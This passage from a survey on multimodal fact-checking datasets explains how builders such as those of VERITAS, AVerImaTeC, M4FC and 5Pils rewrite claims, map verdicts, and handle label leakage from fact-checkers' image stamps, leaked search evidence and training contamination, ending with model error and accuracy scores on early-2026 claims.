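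If a dataset contains only the addresses of its images, links keep breaking after its release. The *M4FC dataset* (2026) has annotations for 4,982 images but not the images themselves, which users download with the project's code. 5Pils works the same way. Many images can be lost this way. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) reports that 3,027 of the 4,285 images (71%) in Fin-Fact, a dataset of financial claims, could be downloaded. The researchers could keep only 1,741 of the 2,529 claims that had come with images or other media.

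### Rewriting the claim

Fact-checkers write the claim field of a ClaimReview entry for readers who have the article in front of them. Rothermel and colleagues found entries that gave away the verdict, were not full sentences, or opened with padding such as "Social media posts claiming". Many did not mention the image. The problem was worse in Fin-Fact, where a substantial share of the claims were bare phrases such as "Google PhoneBook" or "Barack Obama's Net Worth" that cannot be true or false.

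Builders therefore rewrite the claim so that it stands alone. Before doing this, Rothermel and colleagues chose up to four media items to go with each claim. They removed near-identical images, using a similarity score cut-off of 0.85 out of 1, and had language models remove irrelevant ones. The similarity rule is sensible for reposts, but it could also delete one image from a comparison between a genuine photograph and a lightly altered copy.

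A language model then wrote the claim as a short statement in its original language, using the article, the recovered post and details such as who made the claim and when. If there was an image, the statement had to refer to it.

The main risk is that the rewriter has already seen the answer. A model told that a photograph dates from 2013 may hint at the date in the claim, or add a detail that was never in the post. In 5Pils, for example, the day and month given for the Kabul photograph were invented. The risk is greater for the repaired version of Fin-Fact, because the researchers gave the rewriting model the label as well as the evidence. Rothermel and colleagues used other models to find claims that revealed the verdict, lacked a necessary image or ran over 70 words, and rejected 480 claims.

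They also tested how much the result depends on the choice of model by regenerating 689 claims from late 2025 with different models doing the rewriting. The new versions made the same core assertions with small differences in wording, and the overall scores barely moved. The average squared difference was 0.0069, about what one completely reversed verdict among the 689 would cause. This is good evidence that the wording is stable, but it doesn't rule out that both sets of models picked up a hint from the same article.

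In Xu and colleagues' RW-Post dataset, each record contains the claim as Snopes stated it, along with the text and image of the original post. The post provides the context that a rewriter would otherwise have to add.

Some articles check several claims, so one article does not always correspond to one record. Dufour and colleagues set such articles aside. The annotators of AVerImaTeC extracted every claim and kept those that came with an image.

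### Mapping the verdict

Fact-checkers' ratings include "half true", "legend" and "three Pinocchios" (more Pinocchios mean a worse falsehood). The simplest way to handle this variety is to merge the ratings into a few classes. Xu and colleagues did this with Snopes's ratings and left out those unrelated to accuracy, such as satire.

| RW-Post label | Snopes ratings |
|---|---|
| True | True, Correct Attribution, Legit |
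| False | False, Miscaptioned, Fake, Legend, Scam, Misattributed |
| Mixture | Mostly False, Mixture, Mostly True |
| Outdated | Outdated |
| Unproven | Unfounded, Unproven, Research in Progress |

Merging labels is easy, but it hides differences between items. A genuine photograph with a wrong caption and a fabricated photograph both become "False", although a system needs quite different abilities to detect them. "Mostly True" and "Mostly False" also share a label. Xu and colleagues keep the 218 items labelled "Mixture" or "Outdated" in a separate set and use only the other three labels in their main test.

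RW-Post treats "Miscaptioned" as false, whereas Fauxtography leaves such items out and VERITE takes nothing else from Snopes.

#### Four scores in place of one label

Rothermel and colleagues decided that a single label mixes up separate questions, so VERITAS scores each question separately. Scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning complete uncertainty. Scores below −1/3 count as negative and scores above 1/3 as positive.

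| Score | What it measures | Misleading claims it decided |
|---|---|---|
| Media authenticity | Whether the image or video is a real recording or a fabrication | Does not count |
| Media contextualisation | Whether the claim presents the image or video correctly | 5,722 |
| Veracity | Whether the statement is true | 6,539 |
| Context coverage | Whether the claim misleads by leaving out something important | 192 |

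The overall score, which Rothermel and colleagues call integrity, is the lowest of the last three:

integrity = min(contextualisation, veracity, context coverage)

Suppose a claim presents its image correctly (1), is probably true (2/3), but leaves out a fact that changes the impression it gives (−2/3). Its integrity is the minimum of these scores, −2/3, so the claim counts as "compromised", VERITAS's term for a misleading claim. The average would be 1/3, on the edge of acceptable. The minimum is the better rule here because one serious flaw is enough to mislead people.

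Authenticity has no effect on integrity because a fabricated image does not always deceive. Someone who posts an AI-generated picture and says it is AI-generated misleads nobody. If they present it as a news photograph, the contextualisation score falls, which lowers integrity.

The models answer the questions in order and stop after a negative answer on contextualisation or veracity, since later answers would hardly change the overall result. The Kabul photograph from the first section would score high for authenticity, since nobody had altered it, and low for contextualisation, since it showed Tacloban in 2013. Scoring would stop there, with an integrity near −1. For a claim without an image, scoring begins at veracity.

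The counts in the table's last column depend on how many claims reached each question. Of the 12,453 misleading claims in VERITAS, 46% failed the question about the image's context and 53% failed the one about the truth of the statement. Only 1.5% were true statements that misled by omission. Context coverage is a useful idea, but VERITAS has 192 of these cases over 25 quarters, too few to show much about how well a system detects them.

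#### Who does the scoring

Four language models from different companies (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick) score each claim, and the final score is their average. Rothermel and colleagues dropped a claim if any two models' scores differed by more than 1, so a final score of 0 cannot come from one model answering "certainly true" and another "certainly false". Each model also writes a paragraph of reasons drawn from the fact-check article, and another model condenses the four paragraphs into one.

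Because the models all work from the same article, agreement between them shows only that they interpreted it in the same way, and a mistake by the fact-checker would carry over into their scores. Using the article's reasoning has one advantage over using the rating alone. PolitiFact and HKBU Fact Check largely agreed on the facts about the photographs of Ukrainians at prayer but gave them different ratings, and a model that reads both articles could give them similar scores.

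People who scored a sample of claims agreed closely with the models on integrity but much less on authenticity, and Rothermel and colleagues examined why. A staged scene, for example, is an unaltered recording of something that did not really happen, and a screenshot of a fake picture is a genuine screenshot. Both can count as authentic under the VERITAS definition, but a reasonable person might disagree. The models were uncertain about the authenticity of more than a fifth of the images and videos that have this score (2,591 of roughly 12,000).

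Illustrative pictures cause a different error. If a post about a new law shows a stock photograph of a parliament, the picture neither supports nor contradicts the statement, so the correct contextualisation score is 0. The models sometimes judged the statement instead and gave the picture a negative score. The overall verdict was often still correct because the statement was false anyway. Researchers who use VERITAS to study out-of-context images should be careful, since some of the 5,722 claims in the table may contain an irrelevant picture rather than a misrepresented one.

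### Reconstructing the check by hand

AVerImaTeC is meant to record how a person could reach the verdict, as well as the verdict itself. Twenty people in the United States and Britain annotated the claims in up to five phases, and nobody handled the same claim twice.

In the first phase, an annotator reads the article, extracts each claim that comes with an image and adds any context needed to understand it on its own, such as a name or a place. The annotator also records the claim's speaker, publisher, date and location, splits collages into separate pictures and looks for the original version of each.

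A second annotator turns the fact-checker's reasoning into questions and answers. One claim, posted on Facebook in August 2020, said that a photograph showed Kamala Harris with her parents and that she was not a black American. The first question is when the photograph was taken, and the answer is 2016. The next is whether her parents were alive then, and the answer is that her mother died in 2009. It takes both answers to refute the claim. The answer to a third question is that the two people beside her were supporters at a gala, and two more questions are about her background. Claims in AVerImaTeC have an average of 2.9 questions, most of them about the image.

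The second annotator may use the sources that the article links to, but not the article itself or anything else published after the claim, because a system checking a new claim would not have that material. If the links are dead or insufficient, the annotator uses a search tool limited to pages published before the claim. This limit relies on dates that can be wrong. The publication dates of web pages are estimates, and for the roughly 5% of claims with no known date, Cao and colleagues used the date of the fact-check, which may be a few days late.

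The third annotator does not see the article and has to reach a verdict from only the claim, the questions and the answers. If this verdict matches the second annotator's, the evidence is probably sufficient. Otherwise, another annotator repairs the questions and a fifth gives a new verdict. This happened for 14.6% of claims, and Cao and colleagues discarded about 7% because the disagreement remained.

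The procedure reduced 2,353 articles to 1,457 valid claims after the first phase and to 1,297 at the end. Most of the early losses were articles that annotators could not open, claims without an image, and claims whose image played no part in the check. Cao and colleagues also removed manipulated images, opinions and speculation. They later removed another 48 claims because the images would not open in the annotators' countries.

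The blind third phase of AVerImaTeC catches a problem that the VERITAS pipeline cannot detect. In VERITAS, four models that read the article can all agree on a verdict even if the evidence for it is no longer online. In AVerImaTeC, such a claim would fail or be labelled "not enough evidence". However, Cao and colleagues warn that the label reflects only the evidence the annotators found.

### Final checks and selection

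In the human check of VERITAS, evaluators read the original article and checked that the claim was unambiguous, that its text did not hint at the verdict, that the media had no labels from the article, and that no image was missing. Missing media was the most common fault. Xu and colleagues also asked whether the image mattered to the claim. Annotators judged that it was presented as direct proof in 87% of the claims they reviewed. They judged it irrelevant in 8%, even though a language model had already filtered the claims to remove those that did not need their image.

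Selection can change a dataset as much as any earlier step. Rothermel and colleagues balanced misleading claims against corrected ones. They also gave priority to claims with images or videos, because the search for original posts had removed so many of them, and let these make up as much as 80% of the claims in a quarter. They took the 80% limit from Dufour and colleagues' estimate of how many fact-checked claims involve media.

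The priority rule restores the proportion of claims with media but cannot recover the posts that had vanished. Researchers with access to VERITAS can at least see the claims the pipeline rejected, since its browsing tool includes them along with the released ones. For each claim, the tool shows the four models' separate scores and a link to the fact-check article, so a user who doubts a label can read what the fact-checker wrote.

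## Images that carry the fact-checker's own marks

When an original post disappears, the fact-check article may hold the only surviving copy of its image, and fact-checkers often mark that copy before publishing it. They stamp "Fake" across the photograph, put a red cross through it or circle the altered part. These marks help readers, but in a dataset they cause label leakage, because they reveal the label and would be absent when someone checks a new image.

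### Why fact-checkers mark images

*Overlays*, a guide for newsrooms from First Draft, a non-profit that advised journalists on misinformation, gives reasons for marking misleading pictures. A story that reproduces such a picture also spreads its message and emotional pull, perhaps to more people than saw the original post. Readers can also copy the picture and repost it. First Draft therefore recommends an overlay, a visual filter on top of the picture, so that any copy keeps the warning.

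In 2020 First Draft studied how more than 80 organisations marked such images. Some warnings, including one in the *Washington Post* and one from the BBC, covered only part of the picture, so anyone could crop them out. First Draft calls this "malicious cropping". As a remedy, it points to the Brazilian fact-checking organisation Aos Fatos, which lays a watermark over the whole image. Dataset builders cannot crop out that kind of watermark either.

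Marks also vary in design. First Draft avoids red and crosses because readers may have believed or shared the picture, and it uses an exclamation mark and a neutral colour instead. It suggests printing the organisation's name, the date and a short reason such as "misleading claims" on the overlay. It advises against generic "false" stamps, which a forger can easily copy.

Under its policy *How we use overlays*, First Draft puts overlays on doctored photographs and on genuine ones with false captions. It also puts them on hate speech, harassment and graphic pictures that might cause harm, so an overlay on a photograph of a massacre may have nothing to do with whether the caption is true.

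Some organisations put their rating on an image. The news agency AFP gives its rating either in the article's header image or in the introduction, according to its *How we work*. A program that downloads the first image on each AFP page may therefore collect the verdict with it. This matters for bulk collection because AFP supplies 24.8% of the claims in VERITAS, as Rothermel and colleagues report.

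The wording of a rating can also show how an image misleads. AFP's ratings include "Altered Photo" and "Deepfake". Annie Lab, a fact-checking project at the University of Hong Kong, applies "False" to doctored photographs and "Misleading" to unaltered material used out of context (*Our Labels & Standards*). A model that reads one of these words on an image can predict, without examining the picture itself, whether the claim is false and whether somebody altered the image.

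### What each kind of mark gives away

| Mark | What it gives away |
|---|---|
| Stamp such as "Fake" or "False" | The verdict, in words |
| Cross or warning sign | The verdict, without words |
| Circle round a detail | Often, that somebody altered the image, and where |
| Side-by-side comparison | The unaltered or earlier picture, or the real location |
| Fact-checker's logo, name or date | That a fact-checker examined the image |
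| Screenshot of the post | The wording of the claim, and often that a fact-checker saved the post |

A side-by-side comparison can contain most of the refutation. In one example, AFP sets a photograph taken in the Netherlands next to a Google Street View picture of the same place and compares the buildings and signs. A system given this pair would not have to find the matching location itself, which is the hardest part of the work.

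Logos and screenshots are weaker hints, and how much they help a model depends on where the dataset's true items come from. If the false items come from fact-check articles and the true ones from a news agency, any sign that a fact-checker handled the image suggests the label is "false". If both come from fact-check articles, a logo helps very little.

Blurring, like a logo, can show that an image came from a fact-checker. *M4FC* notes in its ethics statement that fact-checkers had often, but not always, hidden account names and profile pictures, and that the researchers added no anonymisation of their own. This probably does little harm within M4FC, since all the images come from fact-checkers. But if someone added ordinary news photographs as extra true items, blurred names would become a clue to which images came from fact-checkers.

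### Why marks spoil a test

The case against marked images rests on four premises, and some are more secure than others.

Marks reveal an image's label only if fact-checkers mark false images more often than true ones, or mark them differently. They usually do, since they mark images to warn people. But First Draft puts overlays on some images for reasons unrelated to truth, which weakens the link between mark and label. AFP also has the rating "True", which reveals the label just as "False" does if it appears on a header image.

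The dataset also has to contain the marked copy. The builder decides whether it does, and most of the remedies below work by keeping the marked copy out.

A model can learn to use the mark through training. After seeing enough red crosses on false images, it will treat a red cross as a sign of falsehood. Recent models that take both text and images don't need this training, because they can read and interpret the word "Fake" on a picture. The marks are therefore just as much a problem in datasets used only for testing. Xu and colleagues ran their main experiments on RW-Post without training any model on it, but they still removed watermarked images.

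Finally, the argument assumes that new posts lack the marks. This is true when a claim first appears, because no fact-checker has seen it yet. It may not be true later, if someone shares a copy of the image from a fact-check article with the stamp still on it. A system could fairly use that stamp, but it would be repeating a check that a person had already made.

If all four premises hold, test scores overstate how well a system would do on new posts. For example, suppose a test set has 500 false images and 500 true ones, and fact-checkers stamped 30% of the false images and none of the true ones. A program that looks only for stamps would call the 150 stamped images false and the other 850 true. It would be right about those 150 and all 500 true images, so it would score 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, without having learned anything about misinformation.

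More generally, let *s* be the share of false images with a mark and *t* the share of true images with the same mark. In a balanced set, the program's accuracy is

accuracy = 1/2 + (s − t)/2

If fact-checkers also stamped 10% of the true images, the accuracy would fall to 60%. If they stamped true and false images equally often, it would be 50%, and the mark would be useless as a shortcut (a feature that predicts the label but has nothing to do with whether the claim is true).

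Real systems would use the stamps alongside their other abilities. A system might correctly judge 70% of clean images, whether they are true or false. In the same invented test set, it would get all 150 stamped images right, along with 245 of the other 350 false images and 350 of the 500 true ones. Its score would be 74.5%, a gain of 4.5 points that would be easy to miss in a results table. A system with 90% accuracy on clean images would gain only 1.5 points. Marks therefore help weak systems more than strong ones and make the two look closer than they are.

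Training on marked images does more harm than testing on them. A model that learns to rely on stamps may treat unstamped images as true. New posts have no stamps, so a model that relied on stamps alone would classify every false image as true.

### What dataset builders do about marks

#### Choosing organisations that do not mark images

When Tonglet and colleagues built 5Pils, they left out fact-checking organisations that systematically cover the images they check, for example with a "Fake" stamp or a red cross. An organisation also had to write some of its articles in English, show the image in the article and be a verified signatory of the International Fact-Checking Network. Only Factly in India, PesaCheck in Kenya and 211Check in South Sudan met all these criteria.

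Fact-checkers that don't systematically stamp images may still stamp some, so Tonglet and colleagues filtered the articles a second time and removed those with marks on the image. They also removed duplicates, articles in French, Kannada and Telugu, and articles that did not check an image. These steps reduced the set from 3,424 articles to 1,692. The researchers also cropped out the social media sidebars around some images.

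This remedy is simple and thorough, but it excludes unmarked images along with the marked ones. If an organisation stamps four images in five, the clean fifth is lost too. The resulting dataset covers the places that three newsrooms report on, and a system's score on it may be a poor guide to its performance on images from Brazil or Poland. Tonglet and colleagues' other conditions also narrowed the dataset by excluding publishers.

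#### Removing marked articles one at a time

M4FC, which shares two of its three builders with 5Pils, shows how much was lost through the rule about whole organisations. According to its appendix on data collection, the researchers removed articles by hand if the fact-checkers had drawn on the image, for example with a red cross to mark it as fake. They also checked the address of every image by hand and corrected it where necessary.

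With this method, M4FC could use 22 organisations. The three from 5Pils supply 1,639 of its 4,982 articles, and the other 19 supply 3,343. Some of the growth came from adding languages, but the 19 also include English-language publishers such as Snopes (454 articles) and Lead Stories (328).

Removing articles with marked images takes labour and can introduce a less obvious selection bias. If an organisation stamps its most dangerous or most viral fakes and leaves the rest clean, the remaining articles are its milder cases. The appendix gives only the total after all removals, so it is unclear how many articles M4FC lost because of marks. A person also has to decide what counts as a mark, and the only example in the appendix is the red cross.

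#### Taking the image from the post

The most direct remedy is to use the copy of the image that the public saw instead of the one in the fact-check article. Dufour and colleagues did this in the detailed part of their survey. Their raters also noted small overlays and watermarks on photograph-like images, so researchers can find those images without deleting them.

Rothermel and colleagues use the image from the original post if they can, then an archived copy, and the article's image only as a last resort. They apply the same order when they choose which claims to release, because images from articles often contain "annotations/edits". Human evaluators flagged about 5% of the claims they checked for quality problems of any kind, so leftover fact-checkers' marks are probably rare.

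Using the post's copy of an image avoids almost all of the fact-checker's marks, but it excludes claims whose posts have vanished and loses some detail where only an archived copy survives. The ranking still lets some article images through, so some images in VERITAS may carry marks.

In VERITAS, claims that a language model rewrote to be true keep their original images, so a leftover "False" stamp can appear on an image that the new claim describes correctly. A stamped image in the dataset is roughly as likely to accompany a true claim as a false one, so stamps would not inflate scores much, but they could mislead a system that takes them at face value.

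#### Searching for words on the image

Xu and colleagues removed images with fact-checking watermarks from RW-Post by using a GPT model to look for them and inspecting results by hand. They prompted the model to read the text in the image and look for English words that would reveal the rating, including "mostly true", "composite image" and "satire". The manual checks largely agreed with the model's results.

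The filter needs few resources, works at any scale, and does not require another copy of the image. It is a sensible choice for a dataset built from one English-language site. However, it misses marks without words and cannot determine who added a word to the image. Removing an image can also remove the whole record, because RW-Post requires an image for every claim.

#### Finding a cleaner copy, and using each image twice

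Papadopoulos and colleagues checked that the images in VERITE were of reasonable quality and had no watermarks. When needed, they used reverse image search to find a better version of exactly the same image. Replacing an image this way, rather than deleting it, keeps the record in the dataset. It takes a person a few minutes per image, which is manageable for 338 articles but not for 25,000 claims.

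Replacing a marked image with a sharp copy from a news site makes the test somewhat easier than real checking, because posts often contain small, compressed or cropped images. If the picture was altered, a search for a clean copy may also return the unaltered original, and using it would change the correct answer. VERITE mostly avoids this problem because it covers miscaptioned images. It includes a manipulated image only if the image's maker did not intend to misinform and the claim misrepresents it.

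VERITE's second protection against marks is to use each photograph from a fact-check twice, once with its false caption and once with a true one. A stamp on the photograph therefore could not show which caption is true, and *s* equals *t* in the formula above. A stamp could still separate these photographs from the 324 similar but wrong photographs, which appear only in misleading pairs, so the check for watermarks is necessary.

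Pairing each image with both a true and a false caption can also lower scores. Suppose 30% of the images have a "Fake" stamp, and a system with 70% accuracy on clean images labels every stamped pair false. It gets half of the stamped pairs right and 70% of the others, for an overall accuracy of 64%. Researchers or language models usually write the true captions, which can create differences in wording that systems can use as a shortcut.

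M4FC's balanced setting includes rewritten true claims only for authentic images. Manipulated and fabricated images keep the label "false", so a fact-checker's mark on one of them would still be a reliable clue that the claim is false.

#### Covering the mark

Dataset builders could also paint over the fact-checker's mark. Medical scans present the same difficulty when they have a diagnosis or a hospital's text printed on them. *MedQA-MM* (2026), a study of shortcuts in tests of medical image reasoning, recommends finding such text with software or by eye and masking it only if the scan remains interpretable. By that standard, a logo in the corner of a news photograph is easy to mask, unlike a watermark across the whole picture.

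Covering stamps with grey boxes can create a new problem. If only false images have the boxes, a model can learn to recognize the boxes rather than anything in the picture itself, so builders would have to put similar boxes on true images too. Software that fills the gap with generated content leaves a less obvious trace, but it alters the picture, which makes it a poor choice for a dataset meant for detecting altered pictures.

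### Hard cases

A filter that looks for words will miss a red circle with no text. A person inspecting the images would see the circle, but may keep the image if the instructions mention only stamps and watermarks. It is also unclear who drew the circle. People who spread conspiracy theories like to circle things too, and if one of them drew it, the circle is part of the claim. The only way to tell is to check the original post.

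A filter prompt that lists English words would miss a stamp in Tamil. This does no harm in RW-Post, where everything comes from Snopes, but the prompt would work poorly for VERITAS, which has claims in 54 languages, or for M4FC, which includes the Tamil-language organisation YouTurn. Many current models can read Tamil, so a better prompt would ask for any sign or word that a fact-checker may have added, in any language. Human inspectors notice a large red stamp in any script but may mistake a small Tamil word for part of the scene.

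Collages are harder to handle because fact-checkers make them, often to set an altered picture next to the original, but people also post their own to make a point. A fact-checker's collage reveals the alteration. Deleting every collage would remove a common kind of misleading image, and splitting each one into separate pictures would destroy any claim that depends on the comparison. Searching for the words on Xu and colleagues' list would catch a collage captioned "composite image" but miss one without a caption. Here too, the copy in the post shows who made the collage.

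Cropping works well for removing a banner above the picture, but if a stamp lies over the picture, cropping also removes part of the scene, perhaps the street sign that shows where the photographer stood. Cropped images may also have unusual proportions, which become a clue that an image is false if builders crop mostly false images. The cropped version is the right one to keep when someone has copied a picture from a fact-check, cut off the warning and reposted it with a false claim, because that is the version the public saw.

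A "satire" watermark doesn't show who added it. A satirical website may print the word on its own pictures, giving readers good reason to doubt the claim, so removing such an image would take away evidence that is available in real life. But "Satire" is also one of AFP's ratings, so a fact-checker could have added the word. *MedQA-MM* advises builders of medical tests to decide whether a label on a scan defines the task or leaks the answer. For posts, the equivalent question is whether the word was on the image when people shared it. Xu and colleagues lose little by deleting these images, since they exclude items that Snopes rated as satire anyway, but a builder who wants to study satire would lose much more.

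In nearly all of these cases, telling whether the fact-checker added a mark requires comparing the article's copy of the image with the original post. If the post is still available, the dataset builder should use its image and will rarely need a filter. If it isn't, the best remaining option is to have a person check the article's copy and record any mark that stays in.

### No measurement of the effect

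No published experiment appears to measure how much fact-checkers' marks raise models' scores. Tonglet and colleagues, Xu and colleagues and *M4FC* all removed marked images as a precaution, but none reports a model's scores before and after the removal. The 65% in the invented example is therefore only what could happen, and the true effect may be much smaller in a dataset where few images have marks or where the models are already good.

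Models do take shortcuts of this general kind. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a model can do well on an older dataset, VMU-Twitter, by looking at the images and ignoring the text. But VMU-Twitter consists mainly of manipulated and digitally created images, and its training set has 16,440 tweets about only 410 images, so this bias toward images may have nothing to do with stamps. The gain that Zlatkova and colleagues saw from adding Reuters photographs could likewise come from the style of the captions.

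Training three fake-image detectors on older *M4FC* images improved all of them on newer ones, and *M4FC* concludes that detectors can learn features from past cases that carry over to later ones. That is plausible, but a split by date lets the same organisation supply both older and newer images, so traces of a newsroom's habits, such as how it saves screenshots, could explain some of the gain. Testing on organisations absent from the training data would help separate the two explanations. *MedQA-MM* recommends a similar test by source for medical images with watermarks.

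Measuring the effect directly would not take much work. A team with the pipeline for VERITAS could collect claims for which both the post's image and the marked copy in the article survive, and give a model each version with the same claim. The difference in accuracy would reflect the marks and any difference in image quality. To separate the two, the team could add artificial stamps to the clean images and compare the scores again. The simplest version would be a field in each record marking whether the image has a mark, so that anyone can report scores with and without those images. Dufour and colleagues' notes on overlays and watermarks offer a template for this field.

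## Verdicts that leak through search results and training data

Even when an image carries no marks from the fact-checker, a test can be unfair because the system can get the verdict from somewhere else. It may find the verdict on the web while searching for evidence, which researchers call evidence leakage. The claim and its verdict may also have been in the training data of the system's language model, which is called training contamination. A dataset builder can clean a marked image and filter search results, but removing a fact-check from a trained model is hard, so the practical solution to contamination is to test on claims newer than the training data.

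Suppose a system has to check the Kabul photograph, which Factly traced to a 2013 evacuation in the Philippines. A reverse image search could return the US Air Force page that Factly found. That page is fair evidence because it was online when the claim appeared, and the system still has to work out that the date and place contradict the claim. But the same search could return Factly's own article, a newspaper's report about that article, or a copy of the photograph with "Fake" stamped across it, and the system would then only have to copy the verdict.

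*Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2024) adopts a standard that Glockner and colleagues proposed in 2022. The evidence must be enough to refute the claim, and it must not come from an existing fact-check. Otherwise, test results are a poor guide to performance on new claims, which have no fact-check yet.

### The usual rules

Most dataset builders who care about leakage drop web pages by fact-checkers and pages dated after the claim. They also split the data by date, with the most recent claims in the test set, so that a system isn't trained on later events and then tested on earlier ones.

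| Dataset | Rule for web evidence | Division of the data | Leaky, according to *M4FC* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5Pils | Excludes fact-checkers' pages or later pages | By date | No |
| AVerImaTeC | Excludes both | By date | No |
| M4FC | Excludes both | By date | No |
| VERITAS | Excludes later pages | By quarter, for testing only | Not covered |
| MR2 | – | By event | Yes |
| VERITE | – | None | Yes |

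The entry for 5Pils is vague because *M4FC* describes the two exclusions together for several datasets. For VERITAS, Rothermel and colleagues describe only the date rule, which does not exclude fact-checks older than the claim.

*M4FC* also states its date limit inconsistently. The main text uses the date of the claim, and an appendix uses the date of the fact-check article. The two dates may be only a few days apart, but other people can debunk a claim in that time.

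After filtering by these rules, only 48.6% of the images in M4FC had any web pages left, with an average of four pages each. Some of the others probably had none before filtering, since image searches often return nothing useful.

### The AVerImaTeC knowledge store

Search results also change over time, so two teams that search a year apart will not find the same evidence. Cao and colleagues therefore collected the evidence for their competition in advance and released it as a "knowledge store".

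They had a language model write search queries from each claim and from the annotators' questions and answers. They also wrote misleading queries by changing names, dates and events in the claim, which brought in plausible but irrelevant pages. They ran all the queries through Google and kept the first-page results that satisfied both rules. Then they added the pages the annotators had used and the results of a reverse image search on each claim's images.

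The 352 test claims came with about 786,000 web addresses from the text searches, or roughly 2,200 per claim. Only about 64% of these yielded usable text. The reverse image searches added just 9,717 more, which reflects how little information the web often has about a particular picture.

The store makes results easier to compare and spares teams the fees for a commercial search service. Because the queries drew on the annotators' answers, the store should also usually contain the evidence that settles a claim, which a search of the open web may not find. Teams could search the web as well, but then they had to enforce the rules themselves, as AIC CTU did when it added results from Google Lens.

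### What the rules miss

The date rule depends on accurate dates, but Chrysidis and colleagues warn that the dates Google Search gives for pages are not always accurate. A page may also keep its original date after its content changes, for example when a newspaper adds a correction to an old story.

Blocking the fact-checker's article doesn't block other articles that give a verdict on the same image. Factly and Alt News both examined the Kabul photograph, so a builder who removed only Factly's article would leave Alt News's verdict in the results. A longer list of blocked sites helps, but it won't include every news site or forum that repeats a fact-check. Reuters and AFP publish both news and fact-checks, so blocking them entirely removes good evidence, while allowing them risks leaking a verdict.

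Leaks are harder to judge when an old claim comes back. If a photograph circulated with the same false caption in 2023 and again in 2026, a fact-check from 2023 passes the date rule. Someone checking the new post would want to find that fact-check, and a useful tool should find it too. But it is still a leak if the test is meant to measure whether the system can check a claim by itself.

### How much evidence leaked

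In 2024, Chrysidis and colleagues tried to measure leakage in five widely used datasets. They collected 91,632 articles from 2016 to 2022, about a third each from fact-checkers, credible news sources and unreliable ones. They trained a classifier to tell the three groups apart, then ran it on the evidence in each dataset.

| Evidence | Items | Classified as fact-checks |
|---|---|---|
| VERITE, true and miscaptioned pairs | 1,094 titles | 45.2% |
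| VERITE, out-of-context pairs | 517 titles | 14.5% |
| NewsCLIPpings, evidence added later | 45,907 titles | 14.1% |
| FACTIFY, refuted claims | 8,500 articles | 95.0% |
| FACTIFY, other claims | 34,000 articles | 6.4% |
| MOCHEG | 27,528 snippets | 83.6% |
| LIAR-PLUS | 10,238 statements | 98.5% |

The high figures for MOCHEG and LIAR-PLUS, a text-only dataset, are unsurprising because their evidence comes from fact-check articles. The problem is worse in FACTIFY, where the documents for refuted claims come from fact-checking sites and the others come from news outlets, so a system can predict the label from the kind of document alone.

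The percentages for titles are rough, because the classifier was right about 79.5% of titles at best when it did not know which website they came from, and these datasets did not include that information. NewsCLIPpings pairs news photographs with either their own captions or mismatched ones. Fact-checkers had little reason to examine these pairs, so much of its 14.1% may be classifier error. The 45.2% for VERITE is too high for such error to explain. Its false captions came from Snopes and Reuters articles, and searching for the captions tends to return those articles or similar ones. Some of the titles reveal little about the verdict, such as Snopes's "Does This NASA Photo Show a 'Portal' and 'Wall' on Mars?", but the full article would reveal it.

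Chrysidis and colleagues did not test how much scores would fall without the leaked evidence. Papadopoulos, Chrysidis and colleagues (2026) give a partial answer for the date rule in *Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild*. They collected 5,704 posts from X with labels from Community Notes, and found that 49.9% of the articles they retrieved as evidence were newer than the post. They then tested 17 systems with all the evidence and with only the older articles. Fourteen did worse without the newer articles, but none lost more than 3.2 points, and the best system fell only from 63.1 to 62.2.

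That effect is small, but it probably understates the problem for datasets built from fact-checks, because every claim in them has a fact-check somewhere on the web, while many posts on X have none. Most of the systems also scored below 60, where guessing would give about 50, so their scores had little room to drop.

Search results can reveal whether a caption is true even when they contain no verdict. A search for a true caption may return the article it came from, and a near-perfect match then suggests "true". Blocking a list of fact-checkers would not remove this shortcut. Papadopoulos and colleagues report that MUSE, a simple method that relies on how similar a claim is to the material retrieved for it, scored 80.5% on VERITE but 53.4%, close to guessing, on the posts from X. Another system, AITR, fell from 81% to 71% on VERITE without the similarity scores.

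### Testing models on claims from before and after their training

Splitting a dataset by date protects against contamination only if the model's training data ends before the test claims begin. M4FC's test claims run from January 2023 to September 2024, and the newest in AVerImaTeC is from March 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has training data up to the end of August 2025, so that data could include the fact-check of every claim in both datasets.

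Rothermel and colleagues used VERITAS to see how much this matters. They had eight models score 2,500 claims, 100 from each quarter from 2020 to early 2026, without a web search. They then examined how each model's error changed around its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends.

Their measure is the mean squared error, the average of the squared distance between the model's score and the correct one:

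MSE = (1/N) Σ (model's score − correct score)²

VERITAS scores claims from −1 to 1 and squares each error, so a perfect model has an error of 0, and calling a thoroughly misleading claim fully acceptable gives an error of 4. Always answering 0, or "unsure", gives an error of about 1, since most correct scores are near −1 or 1. A confident answer therefore has a lower expected error than "unsure" only if its chance of being right is more than three in four.

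All eight models did worse on claims from after their training cutoffs. Their average error rose from roughly 0.6 to above 0.8, close to the error from always answering "unsure". For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from about 0.3 to over 0.7, so testing that model only on older claims would have understated its error on new ones by more than half.

These are smoothed curves from single runs, and few claims date from after the newest models' cutoffs, only about 230 for GPT-5.2. The size of the rise is therefore less certain than its direction.

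### Scores for the first quarter of 2026

The 1,000 claims dated January to March 2026 give the cleanest results because they are newer than the training data of every model tested. Rothermel and colleagues ran each model once without search and once with it. Models could run up to five searches per claim, and the search tool removed pages newer than the claim. Accuracy here means correctly sorting claims into misleading, unsure and acceptable.

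| Model | Error without search | Error with search | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.453 | 0.183 | 62.2% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.632 | 0.275 | 81.4% | 90.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 0.887 | 0.318 | 69.8% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.701 | 0.353 | 42.0% | 77.1% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.675 | 0.360 | 77.2% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.636 | 0.388 | 81.1% | 82.9% |
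| GPT-4o | 0.826 | 0.841 | 45.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.943 | 0.863 | 44.2% | 50.2% |

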